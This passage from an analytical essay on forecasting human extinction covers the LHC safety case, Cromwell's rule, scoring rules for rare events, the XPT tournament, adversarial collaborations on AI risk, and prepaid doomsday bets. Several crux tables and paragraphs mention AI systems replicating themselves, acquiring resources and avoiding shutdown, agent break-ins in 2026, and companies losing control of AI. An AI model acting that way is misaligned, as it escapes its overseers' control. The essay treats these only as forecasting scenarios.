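- Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
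- If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that stuck in the Earth long ago.
- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but Mangano spoke of one below 10^(−40) in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No chain of human reasoning is that reliable. If the analysis had only a one in a million chance of containing an error, and the chance of disaster given an error were also one in a million, the risk would be 10^(−12), or 10^28 times higher.

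Backup arguments help. If each of the three had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail would be 1 in a million. But the same two people wrote all three and relied on much of the same physics. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three, the chance that they all fail is at least that high.

To illustrate what would make the LHC acceptably safe, Ord and colleagues then set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that meant a risk of disaster below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument, and they wanted more analysis before the project went ahead, rather than relying on the safety report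 alone.

They supported this with the history of an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that it would produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole planet into an exotic form of matter. An influential paper put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case was flawed because it relied on the survival of the Earth and stars without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it.

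This is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw, they got an even lower limit, less than one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion, and many errors, such as a misprinted exponent, have no bearing on whether the danger is real. So the chance of disaster given a flaw could be far below 0.15%. But Ord and colleagues are right that anyone who claims this should have to argue for it, and one corrected flaw isn't enough evidence.

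The LHC has since run without destroying the Earth, but this is weak evidence about who was right, because even someone who had put the chance of disaster at 1% would have expected to survive.

### When is a tiny probability justified?

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the term "Cromwell's rule" for the principle that nobody should assign a probability of zero or one to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley thought that even the theory that the moon is made of green cheese should get a small probability, perhaps one in a million, in case astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

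Cromwell's rule excludes the answers of exactly zero that some XPT forecasters gave, but it sets no minimum above zero. Mangano's 10^(−40) satisfies the rule and is still almost impossible to shift with evidence. Raising it to an even chance would take 40 independent observations, each ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Yudkowsky proposed a more demanding test in his essay *Infinite Certainty*. A person who is 99.9999% confident should be able to make a million statements with equal confidence and get about one wrong. At 25 statements to a page, that would fill 40,000 pages, and few people could write that many predictions about technology with only one mistake.

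Alexander's most extreme example comes from a creationist who calculated that a living cell had a 1 in 10^4,478,296 chance of forming by accident, and concluded that God had almost certainly created it. The arithmetic may well be correct, but the creationist assumed that the whole cell came together at random and left out the chance that life began in some other way.

The usual reply is that everyone justifiably holds some beliefs with this much confidence. If a lottery has a billion players, the chance that Bob wins is one in a billion, and we needn't raise it to allow for having misunderstood how the lottery works. Someone could have rigged the draw, but we have no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. In the formula, the chance that Bob wins if our model is wrong is also about one in a billion, so correcting for error barely changes the estimate. Our confidence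 that Bob will lose also passes Yudkowsky's test easily, since we could name a million ticket holders and predict that each will lose.

Alexander mentions in a footnote that the organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot a billion ways. The chance of that is probably greater than one in a billion, so if it counts as winning, it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning.

The important difference between the lottery and the creationist's calculation is what we can fall back on if the argument fails. We would still have a billion lottery players with equal chances, but the writer would have no other reason for extreme confidence about the origin of life.

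Causes of extinction differ in the same way. If astronomers have made a mistake about asteroids, we can fall back on humanity's 200,000 years of survival, which limit the natural risk to about 1 in 1.1 million over four weeks. If the chance of a mistake is 1 in 1,000, the correction is less than 1 in a billion. We have no such record for advanced AI. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the case for AI being safe over the next four weeks is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in that time if it is. The correction is then 1 in 100,000. These AI figures are invented, but any plausible figures would give a much larger correction than the one for asteroids.

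Multiplying the chances of several unlikely steps is another legitimate way to reach a tiny probability. If extinction by some date requires four steps, each with a 1 in 100 chance given the ones before it, the risk is 1 in 100 million. But this estimate is fragile, because one mistaken assumption can affect every step. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that we have badly misjudged the situation and each step actually has a 1 in 2 chance. That possibility alone raises the risk to about 1 in 16,000.

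Yudkowsky's own view of the LHC shows that his test is hard to apply. He admitted that he couldn't make a million statements as reliable as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and expect to be wrong only once. Yet he would have been much more alarmed by a device with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world, and would have stopped it rather than the LHC if he could have stopped only one. This implies that he put the risk from the LHC below one in a million. A person may have good reasons for a very low probability and still be unable to list a million comparable cases.

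Some critics worry that allowing for error would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, so disaster is just as likely if we don't drop it, and the two risks cancel. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related objection, "Pascal's mugging", in which someone makes a tiny probability matter by claiming that enormous stakes depend on it. It argues that this objection has little relevance to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That reply is fair for someone like Colbourn, but the objection still has some force for a forecaster who puts the risk at one in a hundred million.

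Ord and colleagues also considered that their own argument might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we should accept a report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that we should raise it to one in a million. Even with such serious doubts about their method, the average is about one in 10 million, roughly 100 times the report's figure.

### How often do very confident people turn out to be wrong?

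In experiments with true-or-false trivia questions, people who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time. Those who put their chance of error at 1 in 100,000 were wrong about 15% of the time, and those who put it at 1 in a million were wrong about 5% of the time. In another experiment, people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the number of entries in the Boston phone book. The true number fell outside the range 40% of the time.

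Specialists are overconfident too. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political forecasts, about 15% of the outcomes that experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened. Readers of the forum LessWrong take a particular interest in avoiding overconfidence, but of the roughly 1,400 respondents to a survey there, about 80 were at least 99.9% sure that there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy and about 170 were equally sure that there aren't, so at least about 80 of those 250 people are wrong.

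Engineers and scientists have also underestimated risks. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out reactions in one form of lithium. They knew the stakes, and the relevant theory was well understood. Fallout from the test killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

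None of these figures gives the chance that a carefully checked risk analysis is wrong. Ord and colleagues looked for something closer:

| Kind of error | How often |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals would retract if all faced the scrutiny of the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Hospital drug doses | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
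| Spreadsheets in real-world use | 88% |

Many of these errors are harmless, so the higher figures exaggerate how often a conclusion fails. The retraction figure is more likely to be too low, because serious errors can go unnoticed. The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the first example therefore looks optimistic for a single argument that nobody has checked independently. With a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw, that example would give a total risk of 1 in a million.

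We can't turn the trivia results into a correction for extinction forecasts either. Researchers choose trivia questions that people might get wrong, but the same people could make any number of safe predictions, such as that a particular stranger won't win the lottery tomorrow. The results are a reason to distrust a feeling of certainty, but they matter less for a probability based on a long record or a count of equally likely outcomes.

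### Why no track record can confirm one in a million

It would be more convincing if a forecaster could point to many one-in-a-million forecasts that had turned out well. Suppose a forecaster says that each of *n* independent events is very unlikely, and none of them happens. As with the limits on natural extinction risk, the highest probability *p* that we can't reject at the 95% level is the one that gives this record a 5% chance:

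(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*'s last flight. That record couldn't rule out a risk of about 12% per flight, let alone confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000. To support a claim of one in a million, a forecaster would need about 3 million independent cases without a failure, which would take more than 800 years at ten forecasts a day.

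The entire XPT would fall far short. With 172 questions and no failures, the limit would be 1.7%. If each of the 169 participants had answered every question and we could count each answer separately, the limit would fall to about 1 in 9,700. But we can't count them separately, because the participants were all forecasting the same events.

A record can still show that a forecaster is overconfident. Someone who gives 1,000 events a one in a million chance each should have only a 0.1% chance of seeing even one of them happen. If one does, the forecaster is probably overconfident, or somebody recorded the outcome wrongly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions that an AI search tool had resolved automatically. At 1%, even a perfect forecaster would appear to fail about ten times in 1,000 such forecasts.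 With errors like these, forecasters also score better if they avoid extreme probabilities, even when those probabilities are correct.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

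| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between the first two forecasts, whatever happens. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says so gets an average score of 0.000999. A forecaster who says one in a million, which is too low by a factor of a thousand, gets 0.001000, which is only a millionth of a point worse.

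Paleka and colleagues show how this affects a whole contest. In their example, half the questions are coin flips and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only guesses at the coin flips gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does somewhat better than guessing on the coin flips averages about 0.1, which is a better score. Forecasters can therefore get good Brier scores without any skill at judging small probabilities.

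The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters more clearly. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the honest forecaster averages −0.0079, and the one who says one in a million averages −0.0138. Compared with the honest forecast, the one-in-a-million forecast gains about 0.001 each time the event doesn't happen and loses 6.9 when it does, so it scores better on average only if such events happen less often than about once in 6,900 questions.

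A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets a perfect Brier or logarithmic score as long as the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, they lose one point under the Brier score, which they can make up on other questions. Under the logarithmic score they lose infinitely many points, so no later success can repair their average. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for this reason. They also suggest breaking rare events into a tree of conditional steps, so that forecasters don't jump straight to a tiny number. The penalty can discipline forecasts of rare events only if someone is left to apply it, which would not be the case after human extinction.

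*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) explains that no proper scoring rule, meaning one that rewards honest forecasts, can reliably tell the true distribution from one that is wrong about its extremes. A weather forecaster could be well calibrated for ordinary rain and still misjudge the worst floods. The paper suggests checking separately how often an outcome passes a high threshold and how far beyond it the outcome goes. A forecaster of extinction could correctly judge how often catastrophes kill a tenth of humanity but misjudge how many of those go on to kill everyone. We have no past cases against which to check the second judgement.

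Some researchers would prefer a scoring rule that penalizes underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates could lead to far more deaths. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters should instead report what they believe and let governments decide afterwards how cautious to be, even if officials ignore any risk below about 1%. An honest forecast includes raising an estimate because the argument behind it may be flawed. Raising it further to get attention would make it less accurate, and a government that then added its own margin of safety would count the same caution twice.

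## What could settle the disagreement between forecasters?

No one would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction, so the XPT's organisers hoped that argument would bring forecasters together. Specialists would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill with probabilities, and prizes would encourage both groups to share their best reasons. However, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs". At the end of the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'.

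### Why did debate change so little?

The tournament may have given people too little time on any one subject. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, described his experience in an essay quoted by Astral Codex Ten. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and also look at others. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes (questions whose answers would substantially change a forecaster's estimate), such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed no experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look at that progress closely enough to see why he disagreed.

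The subject was also unusually hard to settle with facts. Astral Codex Ten points out that the two groups agreed closely on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies, where past data are a good guide. They disagreed about engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation in the 2025 version of their results (*International Journal of Forecasting*). People may look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when no one will be able to embarrass them by checking. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

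An impartial forecaster could also produce the first pattern, since anyone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The explanation also applies to the sceptics, who are just as unlikely to be embarrassed by their low forecasts for 2100. The second finding is harder to explain away because it concerns a mistake that the organisers could check.

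### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents have to summarise each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

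The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The sceptics also read about AI risk and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind.

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously, which had little to do with their opponents' arguments.

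The two sides seem to have understood each other fairly well. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone to list the best arguments for both positions, the lists mostly matched. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows a gap. The concerned group's first argument for its own position was that survival would require many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out when they summarised that position. The sceptics' first argument for their own position was that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

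Two forecasters can agree on the probability of every step and still disagree widely about the probability of extinction, because they disagree about how the steps combine. With four steps at 50% each, the probability of extinction is about 6% if every step has to go wrong, but about 94% if every step has to go right for humanity to survive.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future much later, with a median date of 2450 compared with the concerned group's 2045.

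Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about timing. But the groups may agree less about extinction than the thousand-year figures suggest, because those figures also include outcomes such as a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being. Agreement about the next thousand years also does little to settle the risk by 2027 or 2030, which is mostly a question of timing.

### What would change their minds?

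A good crux is an event that two people disagree about the likelihood of but would interpret in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues give an ideal example. Alice puts AI extinction by 2100 at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030, they will agree almost completely about the risk of extinction, whether or not the growth happens.

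The participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising ones and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened, and the researchers calculated the rest. The table gives some of the results, with the concerned group's median first and the sceptics' second.

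| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | Catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 23% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% |
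| The XPT's median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that AI alignment has a solution in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 24% / 0.1% |

Each number is a separate median, so the rows don't add up exactly. The first event was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair of opponents, or by about 5%. The median sceptic's estimate will rise tenfold if METR reports such a finding, and the concerned group will worry less if years go by without one. The break-ins of summer 2026 showed that AI agents had some of these abilities, but the definition includes avoiding shutdown, and people could still stop those agents.

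For both groups, the most informative event by 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that respected peers would change their minds only if they had learned something surprising. That is sensible for each person, but if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, nobody will. Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems.

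Arithmetic limits how much sceptics can expect any event to move them. A consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because the average would then be above 0.1%.

The answers also depended on how long people thought. When sceptics spent ten minutes on nearly the same METR question, their median probability of a catastrophe, if the event happened, was 0.25%, compared with 1% after an hour. On the question about escalating deaths, the concerned group said 37% in the short exercise and 17% in the long one, perhaps because in the long one they had considered how strongly governments would react. People may not respond to real events as they predicted in 2023.

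Some events would even push forecasters further apart. If transformative AI arrived within the period of their forecasts, Grilo's estimate of extinction would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, and Colbourn's from 50% to 90%. The gap between them would grow from about 50 to about 90 percentage points, although the ratio of their estimates would fall from 5 million to 9,000.

### Growing a tree of questions

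For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to look for better cruxes. A conditional tree starts with a person's estimate of how likely the final outcome is, here AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewer asks for an earlier event that is at least 10% likely and would change the estimate a lot. The tree then splits into a branch where the event happens and one where it doesn't, and either branch can split again.

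This small tree uses invented numbers. A forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%. They see a 10% chance of a serious AI disaster by 2030, and their estimate would rise to 5.5% if it happened and fall to 0.5% if it didn't. If the disaster happens, they see a 25% chance that governments still fail to control AI by 2050. Their estimate would then be 16% if governments failed and 2% otherwise. The tree shows that this forecaster, who seems relaxed, sees a 1 in 40 chance that both the disaster and the government failure happen and leave them very worried.

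The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated. McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative each question was as a percentage of what a forecaster would learn from being told for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The best question with a 2030 deadline scored 3.55% and was about AI systems taking away people's basic rights on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The best of the popular AI questions from two forecasting sites scored 0.28%. On average, the new questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones.

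The comparison rests on quick judgements by only eight raters, and it mainly shows how uninformative the popular questions were. The experts and superforecasters also wanted different evidence. Superforecasters learned most from evidence of concrete harm, while experts also cared about whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. If there were no disasters and no progress on alignment, superforecasters could therefore become less worried while experts became more worried.

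The same method could work for the end of 2027, using events that might happen within months, such as a company losing control of an AI system and failing to regain it. It could do little for 1 January 2027, because a tree started on 4 December 2026 could include almost no intermediate events before that deadline except signs that a catastrophe had already begun.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

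The XPT's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. It works as follows:

1. Each forecaster gives their own probability.
2. They also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say.
3. The organisers collect the forecasts and compare them with the predictions.
4. The forecasters whose predictions came closest get the best scores.

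Suppose one person predicts that superforecasters will put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.5% and experts will put it at 4%. Another predicts 5% and 10%. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the first person gets the better score, regardless of what either believes about the risk. The hope is that forecasters who are good at predicting what careful people will conclude are also good at weighing the evidence those people rely on. Hadshar notes some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

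In the XPT, people with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts, though this group had only five members. For 2030, the top superforecasters gave the same estimate as superforecasters overall, one in a million.

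Superforecasters as a group also scored better than experts. Hadshar reports that the whole difference came from predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so they may already know one another's views.

This doesn't explain why the experts who scored better also gave lower risks. That may be because people tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% will probably guess that superforecasters say something similar, and will be right. One who puts it at 20% will probably guess too high, as Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants did. The worried expert would get the worse score even if the true risk were 20%. Reciprocal scores are therefore only weak evidence that the low forecasts are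 correct.

### Who has been right so far?

Thirty-eight of the XPT's questions have now resolved. On the four about AI progress, both groups underestimated how much would happen, and superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probability each group assigned to the actual results.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
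| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The typical superforecaster had expected the gold medal in 2035, and the typical expert in 2030.

By Bayes' rule, an outcome favours the forecaster who gave it the higher probability, by the ratio of the two probabilities. The mathematics medal favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. Together, the four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they aren't, because the same advances in language models led to all of them. Treating them as a single surprise reduces the ratio to only about 2.5 to 1.

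The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. A simple explanation for both the AI and climate results is that experts expected new technology to advance faster than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

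The two groups did about equally well overall, but individual forecasters in both failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes it hard to use the record to judge forecasts of extinction, because the no-change rule always predicts survival and will do well every year until extinction happens.

The most accurate participants were also not noticeably more or less worried about long-term risk than the least accurate. So the record gives good reason to expect faster AI progress than the superforecasters did in 2022, but it is much weaker evidence about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

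There is still a reasonable case for trusting superforecasters more. They have a long record of accurate forecasts on politics and economics, and Hadshar suggests they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration suggested that the concerned group uses longer arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another commenter agreed that this was probably the reason, but replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

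The same commenter noted that the case for high risk hadn't moved the superforecasters even to 1% or 2%, and took this as a strong sign that the case is weak. The commenter added that superforecasters have little to lose by changing their minds, while people who work on AI safety are among the most important people in history if they are right. These are fair points, but the superforecasters' resistance is less convincing now that we know they also gave low odds to AI progress that happened.

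Few of the questions on which superforecasters have proved themselves were about new technology doing something unprecedented. For near-term forecasts, this is a more serious problem than the one critics often raise, which is that those questions all had deadlines of no more than about two years. The short deadlines matter much less for a forecast about 2027 than for one about 2100.

### What survival would teach

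On 1 January 2027, everyone who had forecast survival could claim to have been right, including people who had given extinction a 10% chance. Bayes' rule shows how much the claim is worth:

odds after survival = odds before × P(survival | first forecaster is right) / P(survival | second forecaster is right).

Suppose that on 4 December 2026 we thought two forecasters were equally likely to be right. The first gave practically no chance of extinction in the next four weeks, and the second gave 1%. Surviving those weeks would multiply the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 1/0.99, raising the probability that the first is right from 50% to about 50.3%.

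| Second forecaster's estimate for four weeks | Probability that the first is right, after survival |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.03% |
| 1% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 95.2% |

Only a forecaster who was nearly certain of doom would lose most of their credibility. If the second forecaster gave 1% for every four-week period, humanity would have to survive about 23 years before the odds were 20 to 1 against that forecaster. Survival until 2100 would be almost as uninformative about the main disagreement in the XPT. It would raise the probability that the superforecasters' 0.38% was right, rather than the experts' 3%, from 50% to 50.7%.

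Extinction would be far stronger evidence than survival, but nobody would be left to use it. The evidence people can use will therefore only ever shift towards the optimists, a little at a time, even if the pessimists are right. Survival should still count in favour of whoever gave it the higher probability, but many people will be tempted to treat reaching 2027 as proof that the pessimists were wrong.

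Intermediate events are much more informative. In the adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, while the median sceptic gave 1%. Such a report would favour the concerned group's view of AI by 25 to 1, and its absence by the deadline would favour the sceptics' view by about 1.3 to 1. Either result would be stronger evidence than surviving the four weeks would be against a 1% forecast of extinction.

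### How much weight should the other camp get?

A forecaster has to give a number before the disagreement is settled. One simple way is to average the two camps' estimates, weighting each by how likely that camp is to be right, just as with an argument that may be flawed. Suppose the forecaster's own estimate for the next four weeks is 1 in 100 million and the other camp's is 1%. Giving the other camp a weight of only 1% raises the average to about 1 in 10,000, ten thousand times the forecaster's own estimate. To keep the average below one in a million, the weight would have to be less than about 1 in 10,000.

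Averaging changes the higher estimate much less, proportionally. If the forecaster who said 1% gave half the weight to a forecaster near zero, their estimate would fall only to about 0.5%.

We can also use someone's estimate to calculate the most weight they could be giving their opponents. A sceptic who puts an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% can give a weight of at most 0.6% to the concerned group's 20%, even if they think there is no risk if the concerned group is wrong. The XPT superforecasters' one in a million for AI extinction by 2030 similarly implies a weight of at most 1 in 200 on the AI experts' median. The AI experts deserve more than that, because their record is equally good overall and better on AI progress. Weighting the two groups equally would give about 1 in 10,000 by 2030, a hundred times the superforecasters' median.

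Someone could avoid this result by averaging orders of magnitude instead. If a forecaster who estimates 1 in 100 million gives 1% weight to an opponent who estimates 1 in 100, the combined estimate is about 1 in 87 million. This makes sense if the two have similar views and differ mainly because small probabilities are hard to judge. It makes less sense if they have different theories of what AI will do and one theory may be correct, because the danger under that theory should then be multiplied by the chance that the theory is correct.

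The weight given to the other camp's estimate should depend on that camp's reasons and record, or anyone could dominate the average by naming a very high probability. The estimate must also cover the same event and deadline. Few of the people most worried about AI have given a 1% chance of extinction within four weeks. The invented forecaster who expected dangerous AI soon, but allowed time for it to kill everyone, put extinction at 1 in 400,000 by 1 January 2027 and 1 in 160 by the end of 2027. Giving that forecaster a weight of 10% contributes 1 in 4 million to the average for the first date and 1 in 1,600 to the average for the second. Taking worried forecasters seriously can therefore rule out a tiny estimate for the following year and still leave the four-week estimate very low.

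Alexander started from the other side, putting the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before the tournament. He thought moon-landing deniers should defer to experts, so it seemed hypocritical not to do so himself. But he found the superforecasters' arguments, as McCluskey reported them, unconvincing. He settled on 20% to 25%, which amounts to giving the superforecasters' median a weight between a quarter and two-fifths.

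He also considered acting on the averaged figure while continuing to report his original one, so that other people wouldn't count the same opinions twice. If forecasters publish averages of each other's views, and others then average those, the forecasts will converge even if no one has learned anything new about AI.

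## How do bets on the end of the world work?

People who can't resolve a disagreement about a forecast sometimes bet on it. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on very fast economic growth, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033.

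MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 60/(60 + 240), or 20%. If both sides only want to make money, his side must think the chance is above 20% and Moll's must think it is below. A bet on human extinction can't reveal beliefs in the same way, because nobody will collect winnings if humanity dies out.

### Why the optimist pays first

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist each stake $100 on whether humanity will go extinct by 2030. If humanity survives, the pessimist loses $100. If it doesn't, nobody is left to pay or collect. The pessimist should therefore refuse the bet even if they are 99% sure of extinction. Better odds don't help, because the pessimist wouldn't be alive to collect a larger payout either.

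A prepaid bet solves this by having the optimist pay the pessimist at the start. If the world still exists at the deadline, the pessimist repays a larger sum. If it ends first, the pessimist has had some extra money to spend. Three such bets, all about AI, were still running on 4 December 2026.

| Bet | Optimist pays at the start | Pessimist repays, plus inflation | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky (2017) | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 |
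| Grilo and Colbourn (2024) | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 |
| Caplan and Colbourn (2026) | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 |

Caplan (2017) published the full terms of the earliest bet, which Yudkowsky wrote. They cover only a world ended by "nonaligned AI", so Caplan would officially win if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world. He said he would have accepted the same odds for the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

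Under the bet's terms, if people still seem to be living on the Earth's surface and nobody definitely knows of an AGI, Yudkowsky can't avoid paying by arguing that we live in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving us. If Caplan dies, Yudkowsky owes the money to Caplan's heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt only after inheriting more than $200 from him.

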